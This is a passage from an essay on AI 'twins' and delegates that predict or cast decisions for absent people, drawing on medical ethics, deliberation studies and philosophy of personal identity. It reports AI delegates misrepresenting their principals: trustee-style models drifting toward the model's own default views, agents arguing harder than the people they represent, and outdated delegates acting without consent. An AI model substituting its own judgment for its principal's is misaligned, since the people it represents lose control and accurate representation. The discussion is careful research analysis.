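Marchegiani notes that a model fine-tuned on a patient's messages can lose track of when and to whom the patient wrote them. A remark made in anger at 25 may then count as much as a considered one at 60. This is a good reason to keep dates in the record and put important statements in the prompt, but a weaker reason to reject twins in general. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude material that no longer represents them, such as posts from more than a decade ago.

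Earp and colleagues also argue that relatives, too, rely on old memories, and that many directives are years out of date. A twin could include messages from the weeks before the patient lost capacity, when a surrogate may not have been in touch. This is an advantage after a sudden accident, but after a long illness those messages may reflect pain or despair that would have passed. The stability studies suggest giving a recent statement some extra weight without letting it replace earlier ones.

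None of this helps once a patient has been incapacitated for years. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes a person's preferences about a future state of health from the preferences of the person in that state. A record from before the illness can contain only the first kind. A patient in a coma may have no later preferences to consider, but a person with dementia may go on wanting and enjoying things for a decade.

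### The dispute between Dworkin and Dresser

In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to be one of the happiest people he had known. She read mysteries, although her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and in art class she painted nearly the same picture each time. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin took up her case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Suppose Margo, while competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure. Should her doctors give them to her?

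Dworkin concludes that they should follow the document. He separates experiential interests, such as pleasure and freedom from pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole good by their own convictions. Margo can still enjoy a sandwich, but she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her earlier view is the only one she has. Dworkin thinks the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives by such convictions, and he calls the authority of the earlier decision precedent autonomy. Her present contentment doesn't cancel that authority, because she hasn't reconsidered the decision and can't.

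The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should treat her. Dresser argues that many people don't live by a plan for their whole life and care more about enjoying each day. People who sign directives may know little about what dementia is like, and Margo can't revise hers in light of how her life turned out. If she has lost most of her memories and concerns, she may no longer be the same person who signed. Society also has its own reasons to protect a conscious patient who plainly enjoys being alive.

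The point about ignorance has some empirical support, since people tend to underestimate how well they will adapt to illness. But it doesn't apply to everyone. A nurse who had looked after dementia patients for thirty years could sign the same directive knowing how content some of them are. Dworkin's view is strongest in her case, and anyone who would still treat her has to rely on Dresser's other arguments.

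Dworkin's view has a difficult case of its own. Imagine someone who demanded every possible treatment while competent, and who now struggles in fear whenever staff insert a tube. If lost capacity leaves the earlier decision in force, it seems to do so here too, although few people would want to hold the patient down for months. The disagreement comes down to whether people who can no longer reflect on their lives remain bound by their last reflections, or whether the authority of those reflections fades and leaves the person's present interests to decide. (General theories of how to weigh a person's earlier and later selves are a larger subject.)

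### What a perfect model of the earlier person would leave open

Suppose that Margo never signed anything, but that a model predicts without error what she would have decided at 50, and it predicts that she would have refused the antibiotics. Dworkin would have the evidence he needs about her convictions, though not a decision she actually made. Dresser would have no reason to change her view, since she never denied that the earlier Margo would have refused.

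Dworkin and Dresser would also disagree about whether to update the twin. Dworkin would not see the gap between the twin and the present Margo as a defect, and he would say that adding her current likes and dislikes corrupts the evidence. Dresser would see that gap as the reason not to let the twin decide.

A perfect twin could still make such conflicts rarer. Most directives don't say what should happen if the patient turns out to be happy, but someone could ask the twin. If the earlier Margo would have said "then treat me", Dworkin and Dresser can both accept the antibiotics, but if she would have refused anyway, the dispute remains. Asking the twin which Margo should have authority doesn't resolve it, because the twin would give the earlier Margo's answer.

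Substituted judgment means making the choice Margo would make if she were able to, but that wording is also ambiguous. It could refer to Margo at 50, imagining dementia, or to a Margo who became lucid for an hour, remembered the past five contented years and knew that she was about to lose her capacity again. These two could choose differently, so someone has to pick one before the twin can make a prediction.

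A predictor could similarly aim for what a patient would actually have said or for what fits their deeper values. Earp and colleagues choose the latter. A patient with a morbid fear of needles might have refused a drip that they needed and, on reflection, wanted, and they think the predictor should recommend the drip. That aim is reasonable, but the recommendation reflects the patient's considered judgment and does not forecast their choice. It would count as a mistake in the usual tests, which compare predictions with people's stated choices.

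Finally, the twin has no information about how Margo is now. Earp and colleagues say that doctors should ask incapacitated patients about their current attitudes, as far as they can express them, both as clues to their earlier preferences and because those attitudes may matter in their own right. If Margo pulls out her drip, her doctors need to know whether she objects to the treatment, is in pain or just dislikes the tape on her arm, and they can learn that only from her and the people who look after her.

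## AI delegates that vote and deliberate for a person

A delegate's vote counts as soon as the delegate casts it, without a person approving it first, whereas a doctor can still decide against a twin's prediction about an unconscious patient. The principal is often absent when the delegate votes, and may not learn of the vote until a week later, if at all.

A person's absence is also the main reason to have a delegate. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose delegates for people who invest through mutual funds. Fund managers normally vote on company proposals for these investors. When the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible took part. A delegate would estimate the chance that its investor supports each proposal, and the fund would add up the estimates, weighted by the amount each person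 has invested. But investors who don't have time to read the proposals probably won't have time to check a delegate's votes either.

The accuracy of such votes is uncertain. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports on models fine-tuned on choices that 267 Brazilian volunteers made between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential campaign. The best of these models predicted 76.7% of the choices of people outside its training data, compared with 50% for guessing. It was more accurate for liberal and college-educated participants than for others. The models had only each person's demographic details and political leaning, and the choices all came from one campaign. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a delegate would do with a long personal record or an outdated one.

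### Representation as reaching the same outcome

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) treat a delegate as representing someone if the group reaches the same outcome with the delegate as it would have with that person.

Let π* describe how everyone in the group would really behave, and π̃ how the group behaves when delegates replace one or more of its members. Let τ be the decision process, such as a voting rule, and f(π, τ) the outcome it produces. The simplest version of the definition is

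f(π̃, τ) = f(π*, τ)

People and models both vary from one occasion to the next, so Jarrett and colleagues compare averages. If g(ω) is how much each participant values an outcome ω, the condition becomes

E[g(ω̃)] = E[g(ω*)] for every τ in T

where ω̃ is the outcome with the delegates, ω* is the outcome without them, and T is the set of decision processes under consideration. Two differently worded agreements count as the same if the participants value them equally.

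An AI delegate has to bring about the same result as if its principal had attended the meeting. It can differ from the principal in ways that never affect the result, such as its choice of words, whereas an exact copy would have to be as likely as the principal to say each thing in each situation. A delegate that repeats its principal's views from two years earlier can fail, because those views may have changed.

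In the experiment, groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom discussed political questions, such as whether to tax large fortunes. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a group statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to act as delegates, writing the criticism in a participant's place. Each delegate received the participant's opinion on the question and what that person had written about other questions. The dataset covered 1,662 discussions and 2,290 people, and the researchers kept 330 of the discussions and 462 of the people for testing.

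Another model estimated how much the participants would like each revised statement, and nobody asked the participants themselves. The estimates were clearly lower when the criticisms came from models without fine-tuning. With the fine-tuned models, they fell little or not at all, even when delegates replaced the whole group.

The experiment also didn't test whether a delegate stays accurate as a person's views change, because people wrote their opinions and criticisms in a single session of about an hour. Jarrett and colleagues intend their delegates for simulating decisions and don't recommend them as substitutes for people in real ones.

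### Wrong about the person, right about the result

Suppose the manager sits on a committee of five that votes on whether to keep the degree rule. The manager would now vote to drop it, but their delegate, built from the 2024 record, votes to keep it. If the other four members vote three to one to drop the rule, it is still dropped, by three votes to two instead of four to one. If the other four split evenly, the delegate's vote keeps the rule, whereas the manager's would have dropped it.

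If each of the other four is equally likely to vote either way, they split evenly 37.5% of the time. If each has an 80% chance of voting to drop the rule, they split evenly 15% of the time. A delegate that is wrong on 33% of questions, like the manager's two-year-old twin, would change about 12% of results in the first case and 5% in the second.

Similarly, when Jarrett and colleagues replaced one participant in their experiment with a delegate, even the least capable delegate changed the revised statement only modestly, apparently because the mediator tended to disregard criticisms that differed from the rest. A delegate can therefore score well because its contribution had little effect. The definition partly guards against this by requiring the delegate to leave the outcome unchanged under every process in T. If T includes a process that needs four votes out of five to drop the degree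 rule, the manager's delegate fails, because its vote to keep the rule leaves only three votes for dropping it. Even when the outcome is unaffected, the minutes will show the manager defending a rule they no longer support, and colleagues may act on that.

Errors are more serious when several members send delegates and the errors point the same way. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, assume that a delegate's expected position is

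λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where θ is the principal's true position, μ is the position the model would take without information about the principal, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the principal reveals more. Suppose two people rate the importance of a degree at 1 and 8 out of 10, μ is 5 and λ is 0.5. Their delegates take positions of 3 and 6.5, which average 4.75, close to the true average of 4.5. If both people are at 1, both delegates are at 3, and the group's decision is two points off. The same arithmetic works for lag if μ stands for a principal's old position. When a whole committee has moved in one direction since its members recorded their interviews, averaging the delegates won't remove the error.

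Their model is theoretical, but Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) found a comparable pattern in a study of American elections. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, they had two models predict the votes of survey respondents in three presidential elections from their demographic details, ideology and interest in politics. The models got about 85% of individual votes right, yet for some demographic groups the predicted vote share was wrong by 10 points or more. Querying a model several times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because if the model makes the same mistake every time, the majority answer is wrong too.

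Chen and colleagues also predict that people who expect opposition will tell their delegate more, to stop others from pulling the decision away from what they want, while people who expect agreement will rely on what the others reveal. If this also applies to updating, delegates are most likely to go out of date in groups whose members assume they all still agree.

### Habermolt

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where delegates deliberate for real users. An agent interviews the user and records what it learns in a single free-text document, which serves as its memory. At intervals the user has chosen, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges this memory sufficient. It then writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and may propose one of its own, all without contacting the user. If the user sends the agent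 to a particular deliberation, it first interviews them on that topic. At the time of the paper's analysis, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

To see how much the agents' opinions reflected their individual users, the researchers measured how similar in meaning the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive.

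This suggests that the underlying model's views were filling gaps in the memory, as they did for the Columbia twins. But diversity is an indirect measure, because users may agree with each other, and varied opinions can all be wrong. Only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who did those interviews may have had more unusual views.

Users can edit anything an agent has written, and the site then recalculates the group's decision. Each week it also emails them one of their agent's recent actions to review. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, or may never have looked at them.

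The weekly email has a further weakness for a user whose views have changed. To pick the action for the email, a model compares each of the agent's actions with the stored memory and scores how likely it is to misrepresent the user. If the memory is two years out of date, an action that follows it exactly will get a low score even if it misrepresents the user's current views.

When a user corrects an opinion, the site records the new text but not the reason. The agent may have misunderstood the user from the start, or the user may have changed their mind, perhaps after reading the group's statement. If the agent misunderstood, its earlier opinions on related topics are probably wrong too. If the user changed their mind, those opinions were accurate when the agent wrote them, and it only needs to apply the new view to deliberations that are still open. Low and colleagues suggest asking users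 which happened.

However, knowing the reason wouldn't alone fix the earlier opinions. A correction usually updates the memory, which guides only future contributions. The site doesn't track which part of the memory led to which opinion, so users have to find and edit the old opinions themselves, which is more work if the agent has taken part often.

### Trust in a delegate that people helped to build

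Involving people in designing their delegates might help catch such errors early. Fell (2026) tried this in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* with 12 people in the United Kingdom, using questions about home energy, such as whether a supplier may slow down car charging when little renewable power is available. A model wrote a description of each participant from their survey answers. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, compared their delegate's answers with their own on three scenarios, and refined the description where the answers differed. Participants and their delegates then answered new scenarios separately.

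Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. On the new scenarios, agreement between a participant and their agent ranged from almost none to complete. Agents always took a side, while people sometimes chose neither, and agents were more likely to express strong support or opposition. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on slower car charging, the agent was in favour and the person against. Like the twins in the Dutch study, agents did best on the questions where people mostly agreed with each other.

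Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had helped make their agent and mostly saw it succeed, because they worked on it until it did. They judged it without seeing how it had performed on the new scenarios. Some even shifted their views toward the agent's. One opposed automatic control of appliances until the agent's answer led them to conclude that they objected only to control by someone else.

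With 12 participants and no retest, the study can't show how common these mismatches are or how many came from people's own inconsistency. One correction overshot. A participant opposed special energy tariffs for poorer households, and the researcher added this to the description. The agent later opposed a new proposal involving such a tariff, but the participant was neutral about it.

A much larger study also found that people liked their delegates, but it did not independently check the delegates' accuracy. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities on topics such as AI and privacy. Each person tried three procedures in random order: discussing the budget with four AI agents, sending an agent that had interviewed them to discuss it in their place, and giving their views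 to a single model that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when people took part themselves, 6.9 when they sent an agent and 6.1 with the single model.

In their summary, the researchers say agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from one of three satisfaction measures. The share would be about 58% and 40% on the other two, based on their effect sizes.

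Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but so did Fell's participants. Participants' opinion of their agent's accuracy also explained almost none of their preference for speaking in person, so even a perfectly accurate delegate might not fully satisfy them.

The same researchers ran thousands of discussions between agents that represented simulated people. Agents had more influence on the final budget if they were instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferred figures. A delegate that argues harder than the person it represents can therefore get that person a better result than they would have got themselves. Under Jarrett and colleagues' definition, this is also misrepresentation, even if the delegate reports every view correctly.

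### Following stated views or pursuing interests

All of this assumes that a delegate should do what its principal would have done. In political theory, a delegate votes as their constituents would vote, while a trustee uses their own judgment about what is best for those constituents. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them.

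Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using four models and 100 invented American voters. As a strict delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the voter would be after a yes or a no. In one version it gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers calculated

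U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

where u₀ to u₅ are the six scores and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. The trustee votes for the option with the higher U. Suppose the scores for "yes" are 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and those for "no" are 60, 55, 50, 45, 40 and 35. With α at 1, "yes" wins by 330 to 285. With α at 0.5, "no" wins by 109 to 77. The person who sets α can thus decide the vote.

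On questions where experts largely agree, trustees that gave heavy weight to the future voted with the experts more often than strict delegates did. For example, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% with delegates to nearly 100% with trustees. On contested questions, the trustees' votes moved toward the model's default, which is the answer it gives when it isn't representing anyone. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default 57% of the time as a delegate and 72% as a trustee. Averaged over the four models, the match rate rose from 19% to 62% for votes cast on behalf of Republicans and fell from 92% to 86% for those cast on behalf of Democrats.

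The trustees' improvement on expert questions may not reflect better judgment. Every model's default agreed with the experts on all of these questions, so drift toward the default would produce the same result. A fairer test would use questions on which the default and the experts disagree. Because the voters were invented, nobody could check whether the strict delegates were accurate or whether the trustees served anyone's interests.

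A trustee is also harder to correct than a strict delegate. If a strict delegate votes to keep the degree rule when the manager would have dropped it, it has made a mistake. A trustee that casts the same vote may be out of date, or it may have judged that the rule is good for the manager in the long run. The manager can't tell which from the vote alone, so a trustee should at least report how it predicts its principal would vote and why it voted differently.

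In their paper on shareholders, Fulay and colleagues suggest another aim, predicting how investors would vote if they had much more time and knowledge. Those votes would reflect the investors' considered judgment, which can differ from what makes them best off. After careful study, someone might still vote for a policy that costs them money.

### Arguments the principal never heard

People in a meeting sometimes change their minds because of what others say. Suppose a committee member presents the firm's files, which show that neither degrees nor experience predicted who did well, and the manager, if present, would have switched to a work test. Jarrett and colleagues define π* to include how a person reacts to whatever happens in the discussion, so a delegate that represents the manager has to switch at the same point, in response to an argument that may not appear anywhere in the record.

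An AI delegate that only repeats the opinions of the person it represents will never be persuaded, while one that behaves like the models in the belief experiments described earlier will change its position too easily. Fulay and colleagues say it is still unclear whether models can simulate the result of a real deliberation between shareholders. Until that is settled, they see AI representatives as a prelude or complement to human deliberation.

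Even if the delegate correctly predicts the switch, the manager hasn't heard the argument. They return to find that the delegate has voted for a work test on their behalf, while they still believe in the three-month trial. Many supporters of deliberation value it because it changes what people think, but a delegate's change of position doesn't change its principal's mind. Low and colleagues point out that reading the group's statement may persuade users later, but that Habermolt provides no way to determine whether the deliberation, something else they read or the passage of time changed their view.

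The study by Anthis and colleagues gives a rough measure of what people miss when an agent deliberates for them. Participants' own budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part in person and 13.9 when an agent represented them. This small difference probably understates what an absent principal would miss, because the participants had just talked the topic through with their agent, and some of their comments suggest that they followed the discussion. The study also had no group that only filled in the budget twice, so part of both shifts may be noise.

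When an argument changes the delegate's position, the system also has to decide what to store. If it records the new position as the manager's view, it treats its own output as evidence about the manager. If it doesn't, the delegate will defend its old position at the next meeting. The best solution is probably to store the argument, show it to the manager and record their response. For an important vote, the delegate could ask for a delay and consult the manager before voting.

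### Expiry dates, fresh interviews and confirmation

No study covered here has compared safeguards for delegates whose principals may have changed their minds, but the earlier figures allow a rough estimate of each safeguard's effect. The simplest is an expiry date, after which the delegate may not act until the principal renews it. The manager's view flipped on about 21% of files within two years, and the twin matched 80% of the manager's views at the start. If views flip, and flip back, at a constant rate, the twin's agreement with the manager would fall as follows.

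| Age of the record | Files on which the manager's view differs from the record | Files on which the delegate matches the manager |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0% | 80% |
| 6 months | 6% | 76% |
| 1 year | 12% | 73% |
| 2 years | 21% | 67% |
| 4 years | 33% | 60% |

A firm that wanted at least 75% accuracy would set the expiry date at about eight months. It could allow longer for stable commitments and less for everyday preferences.

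How long a delegate should keep voting depends on more than its average accuracy. By that measure alone, it should continue for as long as it is right more than half the time, since abstaining gives its principal no influence, and even the four-year-old delegate meets that standard. But the delegate is right only 20% of the time on files where the manager's view has flipped, and those may be the questions that come to a vote. Whatever changed the manager's mind about degrees, such as two excellent colleagues without one, may also have led the committee to reconsider the rule. An expiry date therefore works better with a list of events, such as a new job, that suspend the delegate early. The expiry date also limits how long someone's consent lasts if they have forgotten that the delegate exists.

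Interviewing the principal again before a meeting deals with lag more directly, because the interview can cover the questions on the agenda. Fulay and colleagues recommend collecting investors' views at the start, at regular intervals and before particular meetings. The interviewer should ask for the principal's view before showing them what the delegate would say, since some of Fell's participants adopted their agent's answer. An interview takes more of the principal's time than renewing a delegate, and it can't cover arguments that first come up during the meeting.

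Confirmation, in which the delegate proposes a vote and the principal approves it, is the only one of the three that can take account of the discussion, but it interrupts the principal each time. In the earlier example, asking the manager reduced the chance of a wrong answer from about 33% to 8%. On a committee of five where the others are equally likely to vote either way, the manager's vote decides the result 37.5% of the time, so asking prevents a wrong result in about 9% of votes (0.25 × 0.375). Asking is worthwhile if the interruption is less than about 9% as bad as a wrong result. That is probably true for a vote on abolishing the degree rule, but not for one on the date of the next meeting.

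The principal should choose in advance which subjects need their confirmation, because a delegate with an outdated record may misjudge what they now consider important. Silence shouldn't count as approval, because few Habermolt users ever revised an opinion, and the writers who received AI drafts of their own political views seldom edited them. If the principal doesn't reply, the delegate should abstain or ask the committee to wait.

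Fell's participants preferred a similar arrangement, in which an agent would advise them and act only with explicit permission. Some expected to give it more freedom as they came to trust it. Fell suggests limiting an agent's actions to areas where tests have shown that it agrees with the person it represents. The manager's delegate should be tested on recent rulings it hasn't seen, because the manager's own impression of how well it represents them may be far too favourable.

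## Whether past, present or future judgment should count

Much of the enthusiasm for twins and delegates seems to rest on the idea that accurately predicting a person's decision gives a delegate the right to make it. If that were so, there would be little need to consult absent principals.

1. The twin gives the verdict that the person would give.
2. A decision for someone is legitimate if it matches the verdict that person would give.
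3. Therefore the twin may decide.

Even if a twin fully met the first premise, which none yet does, "would give" would still need a date and a set of conditions. The manager's past, current, later and considered verdicts on the same applicant all differed. If the twin gives the manager's 2024 verdict, but a decision is legitimate only if it matches today's, the premises are true of different verdicts and the conclusion doesn't follow.

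### Preferences that people form while deciding

The first premise also assumes that the person already has a verdict before anyone asks for it. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic reviews two decades of evidence that people often form a preference while answering, so how they are asked affects what they answer.

In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered players two bets. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both paid 9 chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often, but when they named the lowest price they would sell each bet for, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

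A twin could predict both the choice and the price correctly, and it would still be unclear which bet the player prefers. The same problem arises with more serious questions. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and their answers implied that only 4% would have picked that programme. So a firm that has a twin score applicants out of ten might not hire the person the manager would have chosen by comparing two files side by side.

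People do have some settled preferences. Economists who tried to make these reversals disappear with cash incentives mostly failed, but two teams succeeded in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. The manager, with 400 rulings, has had the repetition but little feedback, because no one finds out how rejected applicants would have done. Slovic applies the idea of constructed preferences to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as jobs, homes and surgery. A correct prediction would also be most valuable for these choices.

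A builder can rescue the first premise by specifying the procedure, for example by predicting what the manager would choose after reading both files for ten minutes. But this makes the second premise harder to defend. If two fair ways of asking lead to opposite verdicts, matching either verdict can't make a decision legitimate until somebody has justified that way of asking. Slovic reports that the philosopher Douglas MacLean drew a similar conclusion about informed consent. A doctor who presents the options helps to create the patient's preference, so they need a longer exchange than usual, in which the doctor takes care not to dominate.

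### A correct guess and the right to decide

Suppose the manager is on holiday and a colleague decides on each applicant by tossing a coin. The second premise implies that the decision is legitimate whenever it matches the one the manager would have made, which is hard to believe. Requiring a reliable method would rule out the coin but wouldn't be enough. A neighbour who knows that the manager would lend them the car still shouldn't take it without asking when the manager is at home and easy to ask.

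Deciding has effects that predicting a decision does not. Someone who decides takes responsibility for the result, can explain it to the people affected, and can change their mind up to the last moment. Some decisions exist only because the person made them, as with the advance directives discussed earlier. Similarly, a correct prediction that someone would agree to marry does not make them married. Many people also want to speak for themselves even when they think their delegate is accurate, as in the budget study.

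None of this matters much for minor decisions, such as which printer paper to order. A more defensible second premise would be that a reliable match helps to justify a decision if the person has authorised the twin, or if they can't decide and nobody has better evidence of what they want. But authorisation is also given at a particular time. If the manager authorised a twin in 2024, the firm needs to know whether that authorisation still binds the manager in 2026.

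### Parfit's Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, asks her to revoke the document, and says he releases her from the promise.

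The case is puzzling because people can normally release others from promises made to them. Parfit (1984), who used the case again in *Reasons and Persons*, compares it to someone asking a friend never to give them cigarettes, even if they beg. The friend may refuse because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment. But most of us think that people with clear judgment can always waive a promise made to them, even one that was supposed to be unwaivable. Similarly, if a general orders an attack at dawn, tells the troops to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat.

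Because the middle-aged husband is of sound mind, his wife can consider herself still bound by her promise only if, in some sense, he isn't the person she made it to. Parfit thinks she might reasonably see it that way. On his view, a person survives over time through connections of memory, intention and character. These can be strong or weak, so survival can be partial, just as England after the Norman Conquest was only partly the same nation as before. If the connections are weak enough, she may regard her husband as a later self of the man she married, and that later self can't release her from the promise any more than a stranger could.

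The wife's promise matters a great deal. Parfit points out that I can promise to help you and all your later selves, just as I can promise to help your children, but that it is much less clear that I can commit my own later selves to anything. The young man's ideals bind his wife, if they bind anyone, because she gave her word. If he had wanted the peasants to have the land but had signed nothing and asked for no promise, the older man would be free to keep it. A twin built from the young man's letters would still answer that the peasants should have the land. That answer would be accurate about the young man, but it would give nobody a reason to overrule him at 50.

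Sympathy for the peasants may also influence our reaction. Suppose instead that a selfish young heir makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and that he becomes generous at 50. She has made the same kind of promise and he has changed just as much, but far fewer people would want her to hold him to it. The original case therefore suggests only that earlier values can keep some force through promises that other people made, and a record of someone's values isn't a promise to anyone. Even if the manager had told the firm in 2024 to ignore any later softening about degrees, the firm should follow the manager's view in 2026 unless something has impaired the manager's judgment.

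### Giving each self a weight

Parfit's case makes it look as though one self has to win. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise. He treats a person as what Pettigrew elsewhere calls a "corporate entity", made up of past, present and future selves with different values, and has the person choose by a weighted average

U = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + α₃u₃

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the values that the past, present and future selves put on an outcome, and the weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the person averages over the possibilities using their current beliefs. Past beliefs don't get a separate weight, because current beliefs should already take account of the evidence behind them. Values are different, since they don't all aim at the same truth.

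One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. Because she likes independence, she has always valued the police job at 2 and the conservation job at 6. But people tend to adopt values that suit their work, and if she joins the police, she will come to value that job at 18 instead of 2. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same. If her future self gets a weight of w, the police job scores 2(1 − w) + 18w, and conservation scores 6 regardless of w.

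| Weight on the future self | Police | Conservation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 6 | Conservation |
| 20% | 5.2 | 6 | Conservation |
| 25% | 6.0 | 6 | Either |
| 30% | 6.8 | 6 | Police |
| 50% | 10.0 | 6 | Police |

Aneri and the jobs are the same in every row. A twin that considered only her record would recommend the conservation job, and one that gave enough weight to the officer she might become would recommend the police job.

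Pettigrew sets the weights partly by how closely two selves are connected through shared memories and beliefs and similar values. He also argues, against the philosopher Richard Brandt, that past values may count even after a person has dropped them. In his example, Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest, and now she wants to do particle physics. Thanks to her earlier self's work, she then receives both an invitation to join a band and an offer to study physics. Pettigrew thinks she may give that self's wishes some weight, as a student might go to university partly because a grandmother who made sacrifices for her had wanted it. That seems right about what Blandine is allowed to do, but it doesn't follow that a twin could count the old wishes on her behalf if she would rather forget them.

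Under the same framework, "you'll be glad I did it" is an inadequate defence of relying on future judgment, because the person might also have been glad of the alternative. Suppose someone is choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel, and would become so absorbed in either that they would be glad they picked it. Later approval then supports both books, and only the reader's present taste can decide between them. Aneri, too, would approve of whichever career she had chosen. So even if a twin correctly predicts that its principal will later approve of its choice, that doesn't establish that the choice was the better one.

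### Objections to the weights

The average makes sense only if the values of different selves are measured on the same scale. If Aneri's later enthusiasm counted as 36 instead of 18, the weight at which the police job comes out ahead would fall from 25% to about 12%. Pettigrew discusses several ways to match the scales, but the choice between them can affect the result as much as the weights do.

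The advice can also change with how much detail the outcomes are described in, though the example in Pettigrew's draft seems to contain an error. In the example, someone is deciding whether to adopt a child, Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. When the outcome is simply "becoming Sophie's parent", adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. When the two temperaments are separate outcomes, adopting scores 0, which reverses the advice. But this calculation treats the temperaments as equally likely even in futures where the parent has good evidence of which one Sophie has. With the probabilities corrected, adopting scores 2 under both descriptions.

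The problem can still arise in other cases, such as when someone's values shift to suit a fact they have not yet learned. Pettigrew responds by describing the options in enough detail to cover everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. That may work in theory, but no one building a twin could list all of those things.

A more practical worry is that giving less weight to selves with different values favours whatever a person values now. A bigot would give little weight to the tolerant person they might become. Pettigrew supports this discount because, without it, people could abandon their values too easily. Someone who hates oppression could satisfy their future self equally well by reducing it or by learning not to mind it. The discount discourages the second option, but it also slows improvements in a person's values. Distinguishing improving one's values from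 abandoning them requires a view about which values are better, which no formula can avoid.

The weights on past, present and future judgment are most useful here for describing what a twin already does. A twin trained on a frozen record puts all the weight on the principal's past judgment, and regular updating moves it to their present judgment. Giving real weight to their future judgment would require predicting their later values, which neither people nor models do well.

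### Changes that earlier values can't assess

Some experiences make such a forecast especially difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes an idea the philosopher L. A. Paul developed in a 2014 book. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches people what something is like and they could not have learned this without it. It is personally transformative if it changes something central about them, such as core preferences or goals. Falling in love for the first time can be transformative in both ways.

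The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of durian, a strong-smelling fruit. Someone who has never tasted it can't learn how they will value the taste from hearing that it "smells like dead rats", or that people either love it or despise it. They can find out by eating a mouthful, but people have to decide whether to become parents before they can know what parenthood will be like for them, and the experience may also change the values by which they judge it.

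A twin trained on someone's outputs from their childless years contains no answer from that person about being a parent, because they didn't have one yet. The twin could draw on reports from thousands of other parents, and might predict fairly well that this person will be glad to be one. But predicting how parenthood will affect them is different from their own assessment of whether to become a parent, and their existing values may not be enough for them to make that assessment.

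In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) describes a dilemma about people who try to change what they value. If the new values already follow from the old ones, the person isn't really changing. If they don't, it is hard to see what reason the person has to adopt them. Callard's answer is that people often work toward new values gradually, a process she calls aspiration. A student who gets little from classical music might take a course in it because she senses that it has value and is dissatisfied with her present taste. She may also need reasons that appeal to her now, such as a good grade. Callard calls a reason "proleptic" when it draws on both the person's present motives and the value she hopes to acquire.

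Becoming a parent can work like this too. Thomason explains in a review of Callard's book that people who decide to have children have usually imagined it and watched other families for a long time, so the decision is only one step in the change. Such changes may not require a special kind of reason, since the student could simply want to become someone who loves music. Either way, she acts reasonably on a value she doesn't fully hold yet.

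She has usually left concerts early, so a twin that extrapolates from her record would decline the next invitation, even though she now wants to go. Her stated aspiration should count when the twin chooses for her. But it is weaker evidence of what she will like in five years, because people's hopes for themselves often don't come true.

### Learning, maturing, manipulation and decline

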